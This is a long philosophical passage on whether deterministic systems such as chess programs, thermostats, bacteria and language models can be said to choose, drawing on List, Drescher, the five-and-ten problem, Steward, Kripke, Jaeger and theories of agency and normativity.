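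Even if List can answer these critics, something as simple as a coin toss has several possible futures at a higher level. The physics of the coin, the thumb and the air may fix how it lands, but the description "someone tossed a coin" leaves heads and tails open. List mentions an amendment, suggested to him by David Storrs-Fox, that would exclude the coin. With this amendment, an agent can do something only if doing so is agentially possible and the agent would succeed if it tried. A coin doesn't try to land on heads. But trying is something agents do, so the amendment helps only once we know which systems are agents.

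The choice of description matters even more for the sorting program. Programmers usually describe it by the contents of the list and the pair it is comparing, and at that level the rule still fixes what it does next. Swapping and not swapping are both open only if we describe the program merely as "comparing two numbers", which omits the values that explain why it swaps them.

List concedes that if psychologists found a truly deterministic theory of human psychology, it would undermine free will in his sense, whereas determinism in physics doesn't. By that standard, a program has no alternatives if it is deterministic at every level where we have a useful explanation of it. Whether this applies to a chess program depends on whether describing its goals and options explains anything that its rules don't, and List thinks it doesn't.

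### Options inside the machine

Another approach is to look for the alternatives in the system's own workings. In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher distinguishes situation-action machines from choice machines, both of which can be entirely deterministic. A situation-action machine has rules that map each situation directly to a response. A choice machine represents several possible actions, works out what would follow from each, and selects one by comparing the outcomes.

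For Drescher, a machine makes a choice when it selects an action because of the outcomes it predicts for the various actions. The process is mechanical, but it still depends on the options. A chess program that moved its knight would have moved its bishop instead if it had scored the bishop move higher. McCarthy's deterministic chooser works in much the same way.

Anna Salamon, a researcher on decision theory, broke the process down further in a series of posts in 2009. She describes an algorithm that lists the actions it "could" take, estimates the payoff it "would" get from each, and takes the one it "should", the one with the highest estimate. She points out that rivers, thermostats and evolution change the world in particular ways without doing any of this. This raises the questions of whether someone building an artificial agent should include these steps and, if so, what the agent's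 "could" should mean.

This separates systems that behave equally well. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, calculates the direction in which a network's error falls fastest and takes a step that way. It works very well, but an ordinary step involves only one proposal, so it reacts without comparing alternatives. A climbing plant sends out shoots in several directions and keeps growing the ones that find support and light. It has no brain and compares options using stems rather than symbols, but it still deliberates in a crude way.

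It can be hard to tell whether a system compares options. Some neural networks score every legal move in a single pass and play the one with the highest score, but they may not have worked out where any of the moves would lead. Researchers can run experiments to look for signs of comparison inside a network.

The accounts disagree about the six cases. The conditional analysis isn't in the table because it takes for granted that the system chooses.

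| Case | Several outcomes under slight variation | Several outcomes under a coarser description | Represents and compares options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling downhill | Yes, if it starts near a ridge | Yes, if the description omits its exact position | No |
| Coin-tossing device | Yes, even with no variation | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Only near its set temperature | Only if the description omits the exact temperature | No |
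| Sorting program | Only if the numbers change | Only if the description omits the numbers | No |
| Chess program that searches | Yes, if two moves score almost equally | Yes, if the description omits its calculations | Yes |
| Swimming bacterium | Yes, if its molecules are arranged slightly differently | Yes | Probably not |

Only the last column comes close to the ordinary view that a chess player chooses and a ball doesn't.

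But a system can represent an option without having it. The woman behind the jammed door compares two options, though only one is available to her. A defender of Drescher's approach can accept this and say that she still makes a choice, as Frankfurt's Jones does. The alternatives clause would then require a system to consider several actions, whether or not it could carry them out. This requirement is workable, but it no longer explains how the system could really have done something else.

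### The five-and-ten problem

A choice machine has to work out what would happen if it took actions it will not take. This becomes surprisingly difficult if the machine knows it is deterministic and can reason about its own code. Decision theorists illustrate the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

A program has to take either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it keeps the one it takes. It is designed to get as much money as possible, and it can read its own source code. It searches for a proof of a statement, S: "If I take the five, I get five dollars, and if I take the ten, I get nothing." It takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise.

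S looks false, so one would expect the program to find no proof and take the ten. In fact it takes the five, for the following reasons:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The program finds it and takes the five.
2. It then gets five dollars, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten. In standard logic, a statement of the form "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So the second half of S is true as well.
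4. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, then S is true. The program can prove this for itself, because it knows its own code.
5. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, any system of this kind that can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true" can also prove S.
6. So there is a proof of S. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five.

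The program's axioms are all true, and no step in its reasoning is mistaken. "If I take the ten, I get nothing" is true in the logician's sense only because the program never takes the ten. The choice should have depended on what the program would get if it did take the ten, which is ten dollars.

One repair is to have the program first search for a proof that it will not take a particular note. If it finds one, it takes that note immediately. Finding such a proof would make the proof's conclusion false, so a program with sound axioms never finds one. This blocks the proof of S, because the program could use a proof of S to prove that it would not take the ten.

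Another repair borrows from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The program treats its action as set from outside, ignores whatever would normally cause it, and calculates the effects. This gives the right answer about the ten-dollar note. It is less clear what to do if the world contains an exact copy of the program. Setting one program's action leaves the copy's action unchanged in the calculation, although the two would really act alike.

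Ordinary chess programs avoid the five-and-ten problem. They try each move on an internal copy of the board and score the result, without proving anything about which move they will play. Deterministic systems can therefore compare options. The five-and-ten problem shows that "what I would get if I did that" needs a separate definition, because a program's knowledge of its own code doesn't supply one.

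### The case for an open future

Some philosophers and scientists think that all four answers miss the point, because an agent needs a future that is physically open. The philosopher Helen Steward argues for this in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an agent acts, the agent settles something at that moment, such as whether its arm goes up.
2. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature had already settled it.
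3. So if determinism is true, there are no actions and no agents.

According to Balaguer's *Libertarianism* (2023), philosophers have traditionally defined libertarianism as the view that humans have free will and that free will is incompatible with determinism. Steward's claim is broader because it covers agency in general, including that of many animals.

Steward objects to earlier causes that guarantee what happens, because they would leave an animal nothing to settle by the time it acts. She is not merely objecting that there are already truths about what agents will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, almost all philosophers agree that such truths are compatible with free will.

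The usual reply is that the past settles the outcome through the agent. A chess program's starting state and its opponent's moves determine its fortieth move, but no one can work out that move from them without doing something like the program's calculation. A different calculation would have led to a different move. Steward can respond that this makes the program the place where the move gets worked out, not what settles it. The disagreement is over whether an agent settles an outcome just by making a difference to it, or whether the outcome must also have been open until the agent acted. People who find the second requirement compelling are unlikely to be persuaded by the chess program, since they would expect a system that isn't an agent to work this way.

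The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell offers a more biological version in *Free Agents* (2023). He argues that an organism's low-level physical state doesn't fully determine what happens next, so the way the organism is organised, including its goals and knowledge, can influence the outcome. On his view, evolution has produced organisms that use the noise in their nervous systems.

Animals have plenty of noise to use. Hills mentions the random opening and closing of channels in the membranes of neurons and the unreliable release of chemical signals between them. But he also says that these kinds of noise are consistent with a deterministic universe, and that whether the brain amplifies quantum events is still an open question. The answer may make no practical difference, because an animal that dodges unpredictably will escape a predator whether its dodges come from quantum events or from a deterministic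 process too complicated for the predator to follow. Hills thinks it matters more where the decision to become more or less unpredictable comes from.

Carstensen accepts that any free agent in a world with chance will be subject to some luck. He argues that an agent can reduce the problem by making decisions that change its own motives, because this gives it some control over its internal randomness. The openness matters on this view, but the control comes from the agent's ability to change itself, which a deterministic system might also have.

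Physical openness also occurs in systems to which hardly anyone wants to attribute choice. In their free will theorem (2006), the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen consider two distant experimenters who each measure one of a pair of particles. Each experimenter chooses the directions in which to measure a property related to the particle's spin. According to quantum theory, measuring one particle in three directions at right angles to each other always gives 1, 1 and 0 in some order, and the experimenters get the same answer if they measure in the same direction.

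Suppose that each particle's measurement result depends only on the past and the chosen measurement. Information about one experimenter's choice can't reach the distant particle in time to affect its result, so each particle must in effect have a fixed result for every direction. But there is a set of 33 directions for which no assignment of fixed results satisfies the first condition. So if the past doesn't determine the experimenters' choices, it doesn't determine the particles' results either.

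The theorem assumes that the experimenters' choices are free of the past, so it doesn't show that anyone has free will. One can reject that assumption and hold that the past fixes both the choices and the answers. But anyone who accepts it, and who thinks an open future is enough for choice, has to say that particles choose. Fields, Friston and colleagues (2022) make a more general claim in *A free energy principle for generic quantum systems*: given quantum theory and special relativity, if any bounded system has free choice, then all of them do. The agents that interest them, which they call nontrivial, must also treat different parts of their boundaries differently, for example by using one part as a memory and another to observe their surroundings. Steward and Mitchell also require more than openness, so they need not count particles as agents. In both cases, the additional conditions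 rather than openness distinguish an animal from an electron.

### What ordinary people say

Philosophers on both sides often claim that common sense supports them. Carstensen tested this with online surveys designed to avoid two misunderstandings that had confused earlier results. Some people deny free will because they wrongly take determinism to mean that beliefs and desires have no effect on what anyone does. Others say that free will is possible in a deterministic world because they assume that the people in it can still escape the causes that determine their actions.

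The first survey had 158 respondents, none of whom had a philosophy degree. Each read about a deterministic universe and one other universe, in random order. In the deterministic one, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and beliefs, desires and intentions cause decisions. A man called Louis decides to have French fries for lunch or, in some versions of the story, to marry his girlfriend. If time went back to the moment before his decision, he would make the same decision every time.

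Half of the respondents were told that earlier events in the other universe don't completely cause what happens. The rest were told that everything there is a matter of probabilities, so the man sometimes has fries and sometimes salad when time is rewound. Respondents rated whether free will was possible in each universe on a seven-point scale, explained their answers, and took a comprehension test on the description.

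Carstensen expected people to reject free will in both the deterministic and the probabilistic universe, but they tended to think free will incompatible with determinism and compatible with chance. In a second study, people who believed that everything is physical seemed at first to have a different idea of free will from people who believed in a separate mind, but the difference disappeared once Carstensen corrected for the mistake of thinking that beliefs and desires have no effect. *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*, a 2025 article by Carstensen, Stephan Sellmaier, Paul Taylor and Ophelia Deroy, states the same conclusion in its title.

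This is evidence against some philosophers' claim that ordinary people find free will and determinism compatible, although some earlier studies supported it. It is weaker evidence about choice, because the surveys asked about free will, and someone could easily think that Louis chose the fries without thinking that he chose them freely. The description of his universe also requires respondents to hold the whole past fixed, which is what the philosopher in Kratzer's story did to the judge. So people's answers may not show what they mean when they say, at an ordinary lunch, that a friend could have had the salad.

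## Whether following rules excludes choosing

Someone can accept that a deterministic system has alternatives and still deny that a computer program chooses between them. A program follows instructions that people wrote, so it seems that any choices were theirs.

### The programmer's choice and the program's

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

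Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He said machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people who expect no surprises from a machine assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, a programmer can know every rule in a chess program without knowing what it will play on move forty.

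When a program's move surprises its programmer, it is hard to say that she chose it. She chose a way of scoring positions, and she may never have thought about the position on move forty. Similarly, a general who orders a captain to hold a bridge hasn't chosen where the captain puts the guns. But surprise doesn't show that the program chose the move, since a bouncing ball can surprise people too.

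One could object that the captain, unlike the program, uses his own judgement. The program's move does follow from what the programmer wrote and what the opponent played, but that isn't enough to make it the programmer's choice. If determinism is true, the move also follows from the state of the world a thousand years ago, and nobody chose it then.

*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) restates the objection for present-day AI and extends it to randomness. Rehak holds that agency involves an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems, Rehak argues, get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically. ChatGPT's answers vary because its developers deliberately built in random parameters. On this view,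 the system chooses nothing, because either its developers fixed the output or a random-number generator picked it.

A chatbot's language model gives a probability to each word, or part of a word, that could come next, and a random number then picks one in proportion to those probabilities. If someone asks for the capital of France, the model may give "Paris" a probability of 99 per cent, so almost any random number will produce it. The random number can explain why the chatbot wrote "big" rather than "large" when both were likely, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot wrote "Paris" rather than "Rome".

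Rehak also denies that these systems represent anything internally. List cites contrary evidence from a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encoded coordinates in space and time. Rehak's practical worry, which is easier to share, is that talk of AI agency distracts people from the companies and authorities that build and use the systems and are responsible for the results. But these organizations can be responsible even if the systems make choices, just as a guard dog's owner can be responsible when the dog chooses to bite someone.

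Turing thought that the best way to build an intelligent machine might be to make a simple one and teach it, and he expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside it. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that a program could learn to play draughts better than the person who wrote it. The programmer of such a system writes a rule for adjusting numbers in response to experience, and the adjusted numbers determine the moves. Anyone who maintains Lovelace's objection must then say that whoever picks the learning rule and the training material chooses everything the system later does, which would also imply that teachers choose every sentence their pupils later write.

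### A planet, a program and a clerk

"Following a rule" can mean different things. A planet moves so that the line joining it to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Its motion fits this rule, but the planet doesn't contain or consult it. A computer contains the rules it runs, as coded instructions in its memory, and editing the code changes how the computer behaves. A person who understands a rule can explain it, notice that she has broken it, and sometimes see that it would be silly to apply it.

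A person can also follow a rule without choosing. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) note in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that the theory of computation began as a model of something people do, since the original "computers" were people who calculated by rote. A clerk who adds a column of figures by the method she learned at school understands the rule, but she doesn't choose which digit to write next. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly writes in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that when he obeys a rule, he does not choose, but obeys it blindly.

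Other rules require people to choose. Suppose a company instructs its buyer to compare the quotes from five suppliers and take the cheapest. She selects a supplier by following the rule. Following a rule therefore doesn't prevent someone from choosing, though understanding the rule isn't enough to make them a chooser. Whether they choose depends on what the rule requires. The sorting program's rule resembles the clerk's because it goes straight from two numbers to an action, while the chess program's rule resembles the buyer's.

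A critic could reply that the buyer knows what "cheapest" means, while the program only manipulates marks in its memory. But it is hard to say what this knowledge adds.

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. All the examples he has seen also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". The teacher could give him a further rule for interpreting the first one, but he could misunderstand that too. So grasping a rule can't just consist in having in mind another rule for applying it.

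In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presents a sceptical argument about following rules. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Her past answers don't refute him, because they fit both rules. Nor do any instructions she gave herself, since he can reinterpret their words in the same way.

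She might reply that she has always been disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that a disposition settles what she will say, not what she ought to say if she means addition. People are disposed to make mistakes, and they have no disposition to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime.

Kripke doesn't think a machine would help. A calculator has a limited number of parts, and they can melt or jam. If it answers 5, it may be an adding machine that has broken or a quadding machine that works. To decide which, we normally ask what its designer intended, and that raises the original question about the designer.

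This seems to support the critic, since the program's rule comes from a person. But the argument also raises doubts about what makes the person a rule-follower. On the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about the woman on her own makes her an adder. Other people say that she follows the rule for addition because her answers agree with theirs, and they correct her when her answers don't. People check and correct programs too. Many philosophers reject this solution, and some think that understanding a rule is a basic ability that can't be explained in simpler terms. Until there is some agreement about what understanding adds, it is a poor test of whether a system chooses.

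The buyer can ignore the instruction, and a chess player can decide to let a child win. An ordinary chess program can't do either, so it has a narrower action space than a person, but this doesn't show that it makes no selection within that space.

### Two descriptions of a chess computer

The chess program seems to choose partly because people describe it in terms of options and goals. List instead offers a rule that maps each position to the next and involves neither options nor goals.

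Let L(p) be the set of positions the program can reach from position p by a legal move, and let s(q) be the score it gives position q after looking ahead. In the first description, the program considers every position in L(p) and moves to the one with the highest score. In the second, a function f assigns each position exactly one next position, and the program moves from p to f(p). Both descriptions give the same move in every position.

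List attributes free will to a system only if viewing it as a choice-making agent is "explanatorily clearly superior" to not doing so. He denies the chess computer free will because it fails this test. Human beings pass it, since we often can't explain what people do without referring to their choices.

However, List admits in a footnote that if we need the original scoring function to define f, we may not have really removed the choice from the description. This doubt deserves more than a footnote, because without the scoring function we would have to define f by listing the program's reply to every position, and chess has more than 10^40 legal positions. Such a table exists as a mathematical object, but nobody could write it down or use it to explain anything. The only practical way to define f is to say that it picks the move with the highest score.

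Even a complete list would leave something out, because a program that searched and one that looked up its replies in an enormous table could have the same f but respond differently to changes. If a programmer raised the value of bishops in the searching program, it would give up bishops less often across countless positions, whereas changing an entry in the table would change the reply to only one position.

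List uses a test of this kind to decide whether an agent controls its actions. He looks for the variables that systematically alter behaviour when someone changes them. In people, these are usually mental states such as intentions, not the detailed states of neurons. In the searching program, they include the scores. By this test, the description that mentions options and scores seems to explain more than the map does.

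List's verdict also seems to depend on who is doing the explaining. He says an AI system could qualify in the same way people do if it were so complex that explaining its behavior without referring to intentions became practically infeasible. A being with unlimited memory might always find such explanations feasible, and then it would have no reason to attribute choices to anyone.

List answers that successfully explaining a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it is only evidence that the system is an agent, just as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive. Dennett, by contrast, sometimes defines an agent as whatever an observer can usefully predict in this way. On List's view, an observer's limits affect what the observer can know, but not whether the system chooses.

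This answer works, but it weakens the case against the chess computer, because being able to describe the program in another way doesn't show that it isn't choosing. Nobody can explain a thunderstorm molecule by molecule, so the lack of another workable description isn't evidence that a system makes choices either. Evidence of choice has to come from how well the explanation in terms of options works.

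Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that each of the properties others consider essential to agency depends on a frame of reference, so any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to one. Agency could be relative in this way without depending on how much an observer knows, just as a train's speed is relative to a frame but doesn't change when a passenger learns more physics. But frame-dependence does mean that anyone who says the chess program chooses should also say which description of the program they are using.

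### Small worlds and large worlds

Jaeger and colleagues have a different reason for denying that algorithms are agents. They don't complain that algorithms are deterministic, and they say that the agency of organisms doesn't mainly depend on indeterminacy or randomness either. Their complaint is that somebody has to turn a problem into a well-defined one before an algorithm can start. They use the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds and large worlds:

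1. An algorithm works inside a small world, a formal description that already fixes what can happen and what the problem is.
2. An organism lives in a large world, where clues are scarce and ambiguous, and nobody can list in advance everything that might matter.
3. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization.
4. No algorithm can do this in general. To search for what is relevant it would need a description of where to search, finding that description is another problem of the same kind, and so on for ever.
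5. Organisms do manage it, so cognition isn't fundamentally computation.

A chess program's description of the world contains only the board, so the program never has to determine whether its opponent's cough matters. A human player also responds to events outside the game, and will stop thinking about the next move if the building catches fire.

Rules of thumb don't solve the problem, because an agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it knows which rule to use. What is relevant also differs between organisms in the same surroundings. Water is like thick syrup to a paramecium, which has to drill its way through, whereas a porpoise has to deal with how water flows.

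The regress in step 4 is a real difficulty, but organisms face it too. Jaeger (2023) says in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, an earlier paper on the same theme, that organisms often solve it with simple evolved mechanisms, as when a bacterium distinguishes nutrients from toxins. The bacterium doesn't have to search for a description of its problem, because it has evolved receptors for certain chemicals. This fixed starting point stops the regress for the bacterium, and one could do the same for a program. Jaeger would answer that the program's starting point serves somebody else's goals, but that objection concerns the program's standard of evaluation, not its ability to find what is relevant.

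Step 5 also needs a stronger premise than the argument provides. No organism can find what is relevant in every possible situation; moths, for example, fly to lamps. So even if no algorithm can do this either, an organism that copes with most of the situations it meets might be running an algorithm that copes with most of them. Jaeger and colleagues compare their conclusion with Gödel's proof that any sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system leaves some truths unproved. That is only an analogy, since the proof doesn't show that organisms can do anything a program can't.

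In 1950, Turing answered a similar argument, that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. For example, a rule to stop at red lights and go at green ones doesn't help if a faulty signal shows both. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consult and obey, from laws of behaviour, which describe how a person's body works. We may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still obey laws of behaviour. So a brain could find what is relevant by obeying such laws, even if nobody could write a complete set of rules for doing so.

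This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that being governed by laws excludes choosing. It doesn't fully answer Jaeger and colleagues, who can accept that brains are lawful but deny that every lawful process is an algorithm. They are right that if a process is lawful, it doesn't follow that it is an algorithm. But they would need evidence that cells or brains do something no algorithm could do, and the regress argument doesn't provide any.

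The argument is harder to apply to learning systems. Jaeger says a language model's whole world is its instructions, computing environment and data, so it can't switch to a different way of framing a problem. The patterns it finds were already in the data, even if no human could have detected them. Jaeger and colleagues say much the same about systems that learn without labelled examples, because people still supply the framing indirectly.

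But a world that includes much of what people have written is not small in any ordinary sense, and a lot of that writing is about what matters in which situation. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that computation alone can't cope with the number of possibilities in the real world and that language models have no goals of their own. Yet he thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and that this lets them focus on what is relevant. *Realize What Matters* (2026) even translates the theory of relevance realization into computational principles for organising large amounts of information.

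Jaeger and colleagues could accept all this, because they allow that algorithms can mimic relevance realization in part. They claim only that some part of it will always escape algorithms, so it is hard to say what a program would have to do to prove them wrong. *Genealogies of organizational closure* gives a reason to discount performance altogether, which is that external objectives and training procedures still determine how a language model is organised. By contrast, *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* argues that biologists should not choose either side. It applies ideas about software and reprogramming to living tissue, and also attributes goals and cognitive capacities to it.

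Even if the small-world argument is sound, it concerns the framing of problems, and a system can choose among options it didn't frame. A voter, for example, chooses a name from a ballot that other people drew up. If she can choose within a small world, a chess program might be able to as well.

### When the reasons are equal

A program's rules normally cover what to do when two options score the same. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, think this is where machines differ from agents. They leave determinism aside and rely on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices.

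Chang imagines someone choosing between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist who finds, after careful thought, that she has equally good reasons for both. She could toss a coin, but the decision seems too important for that. She could go through the reasons again. Or she could commit herself to something, such as her secret love of sequins, and so make it her reason for joining the circus. Chang calls this a voluntarist reason because an act of will creates it.

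Swanepoel and Corks compare this with groups of neural networks that vote on what a photograph shows. If "dog" and "cat" get equal votes, designers can have the system break the tie by favouring whichever animal was more common in its training data, averaging the networks' confidence levels, or finding the most similar known picture. If these fail, the system can follow the network with the lowest serial number or use a random number. Swanepoel and Corks argue that none of these methods creates a reason.

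The comparison isn't quite fair, because the photograph shows either a dog or a cat, so the networks disagree about a fact. A person who is unsure of a fact can sensibly ask which answer is more common, but she shouldn't create a reason to believe that the animal is a dog.

Their other example is closer to Chang's. Two job applicants are equally good, and a manager decides to make one applicant's membership of a debating club her reason for hiring that person. Swanepoel and Corks admit that this may look arbitrary to an observer, but they consider it a full exercise of her agency. The losing applicant could object that if debating is relevant to the job, the applicants weren't equally good, and if it isn't, a coin toss would have been fairer. Chang can reply that some considerations are relevant without being decisive, and that a commitment gives them extra weight. That sounds right for a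 person choosing her own career, but less so for a manager choosing between other people.

People are also bad at knowing whether they acted on the reasons they give. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position, and almost all denied that position had any effect. They had broken a tie by position, much as the network did by lowest serial number, and found their reasons afterwards.

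This doesn't show that nobody ever creates a reason. A genuine commitment should influence what the person does later, as when the trapeze artist goes on caring about sequins. But a learning system could pass that test. Suppose a chess program scores a bishop move and a knight move equally, plays the bishop move, and as a result values bishops slightly more when it evaluates later positions.

Swanepoel and Corks would deny that this is a voluntarist reason, because they think creating one requires a sense of self. They may be right, but then their argument depends on the lack of a self, and the ties only illustrate it. Their argument also does not apply to most choices. By their own account, people rarely face options with equal reasons, and a person who picks the better of two unequal options is still choosing.

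### Choosing without deciding

Some of the resistance to saying that programs choose may come from the grander associations of "decide". In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012), the computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposes a way to separate choosing from deciding. He uses "action determination" for working out what to do next from data and rules of conduct, which can include picking from a menu of actions. A driver does this when a traffic light turns red and she has to brake hard, brake gently or carry on.

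Taking a decision, in his sense, requires much more. The decision taker acts in a particular role, with explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of how the decision will serve them. The result is a piece of information that leads other agents to act. For example, signing a contract to buy a car is a decision because the contract has its effects whatever the buyer does next.

Bergstra admits that this definition is exotic. It implies that animals never take decisions and that people rarely do. Software agents usually "choose without deciding" as well, because they don't need to keep a record of intentions and expectations to behave intelligently. He considers decision taking an advanced feature that they could have.

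The distinction between decision and selection helps with Rehak's worry about responsibility. When a company uses a program to rank job applicants, its managers decide to adopt the program, and the program selects an order for the names. The company can't excuse its decision by pointing to the program's selection. But the distinction doesn't support requiring choice for cognition in a way that admits animals and excludes programs, because a dog choosing between two paths doesn't make a decision either.

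Bergstra had doubts about software partly because he found it hard to imagine an artificial agent acting in a role with authority, unless it impersonated a human being. That is easier to imagine now that, according to List, AI systems make or take part in decisions in medicine, banking, the law and the armed forces. If a bank lets a program approve loans, its staff pay out the money because of the role the bank has given the program. It is less clear that such a program has intentions and expectations of its own, which Bergstra's definition also requires.

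## What makes one option better, and for whom

A program that approves bank loans can make selections that are good for the bank but bad for its customers. The requirement's last clause states that a selection must be better by some standard, but doesn't specify whose. Not every standard can count, though, because whatever a system does is the best option by some standard.

### A standard that nothing can fail

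Decision theorists describe what a system wants with a utility function, which gives each option a number for how good it is. Let h stand for everything that has happened to a system so far, and π(h) for what it does next. For each possible action a, we can define:

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

By this standard the system always takes the best action. Suppose a ball sits on a ridge between two valleys and rolls into the left one. The function U assigns 1 to rolling left and 0 to rolling right, so rolling left counts as the best choice. If the ball had rolled right, we would have swapped the values, and that would have counted as the best choice instead.

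The AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that maximising a utility function doesn't show that a system has a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound, but argues that he misses a connection between goals and consistent preferences.

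Whether circular preferences are a mistake depends on what the system cares about. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap she likes. If she starts with an apple, then after three swaps she has an apple again and is three pence poorer. We can call this a mistake only if we already know that she cares about what she ends up with. If her utility can depend on the whole sequence of trades, she may enjoy going round in circles.

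The same problem affects theories of what people want. Crook points out in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that if people's choices define their preferences, then everything they do without coercion satisfies them. Crook therefore judges people by goals they have chosen on reflection, such as health or a career. A man who wants to sleep well but watches videos until three in the morning has done badly by that standard.

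So we have to fix the standard independently of the behaviour it judges, but independence isn't enough. A ball loses potential energy as it rolls downhill, so we could judge balls by how low they get. That standard doesn't depend on how any particular ball behaves, and a ball that lodges in a hollow halfway down falls short of it, but the ball is no worse off there. Something else has to make an outcome count as a success, and there are four main proposals for what that is.

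### The designer's or user's purpose

The simplest proposal is that a system does well if it does what its builder or user intends it to do. A thermostat does well if it keeps the room at the temperature its owner wants.

This standard can also rank single steps of the sorting program by how many pairs of numbers each step leaves in the wrong order. The list 3, 1, 2 has two such pairs, because 3 comes before both 1 and 2. Swapping 3 and 1 gives 1, 3, 2, which has one, and then swapping 3 and 2 leaves none. Each swap of two neighbours that are out of order lowers the count by one. If the programmer had typed "less than" instead of "greater than", the program would do badly by this standard.

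A wild bacterium has no designer or user, so the proposal gives it no standard at all.

Designers and users can also disagree about which option is better. A thermostat that holds a cellar at 20°C does what its manufacturer intended but spoils the owner's wine. Crook adds that the mathematical objective developers write down may differ from the one they had in mind. The thermostat can fail by any of these objectives, so the standard is still meaningful, but we have to say which objective we mean.

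### A history of selection or learning

The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), bases standards on history. A heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping it, so a heart that has stopped is failing at its function. Similarly, the function of the bacterium's steering is to find food. Artefacts also have functions, which come from their makers' intentions.

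Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) also requires learning before a system's own reasons can explain what it does. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the temperature changes. An engineer connected the strip to the heating because its bending indicates the temperature, so the reason for the connection was the engineer's. In an animal that learns, experience makes the connection. For example, a bird that has been sick after eating a certain butterfly avoids others like it because the experience changed how it responds to the sight of them. Neither the sorting program nor a bacterium with inherited steering meets this condition.

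History doesn't always fix the standard exactly. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, swimming towards magnetic north takes them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would poison them. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim up and die. Whether the magnets failed depends on their function. They worked if it is to point north, but failed if it is to lead the bacteria to water without oxygen. Millikan prefers the second answer, because reaching safe water is what helped the bacteria's ancestors.

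A stranger consequence is that an exact copy of a bacterium, assembled by chance with no ancestors, would at first have no standard of success. It would swim towards sugar and live on it like the original, but finding sugar wouldn't yet count as a success.

### The need to stay in existence

On the account in *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), the chance copy would have a standard straight away, because the standard depends on how a system works now. The paper sets three conditions for being an agent.

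The first condition is individuality, meaning that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A cell does this by making and repairing the membrane that separates it from the water around it, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to mark its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on.

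The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This can't just mean supplying the energy, since a gliding bird uses the wind's. Nor can it mean that the system dominates the interaction, because a diver and someone who slips off the same cliff fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues instead write the condition as follows:

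dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike. In the third, the system itself changes some of those conditions during some period T. The diver does this by jumping, which replaces standing on rock with falling through air.

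The third condition, normativity, is that the system regulates its interactions by a norm that it generates. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from her own body but don't serve any such norm. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by its own body's standard, but the mother does the warming. An agent can fail to do what it needs to do, whereas planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) similarly says that goals replace equilibria in agents, which explains why the ball's resting place isn't its goal.

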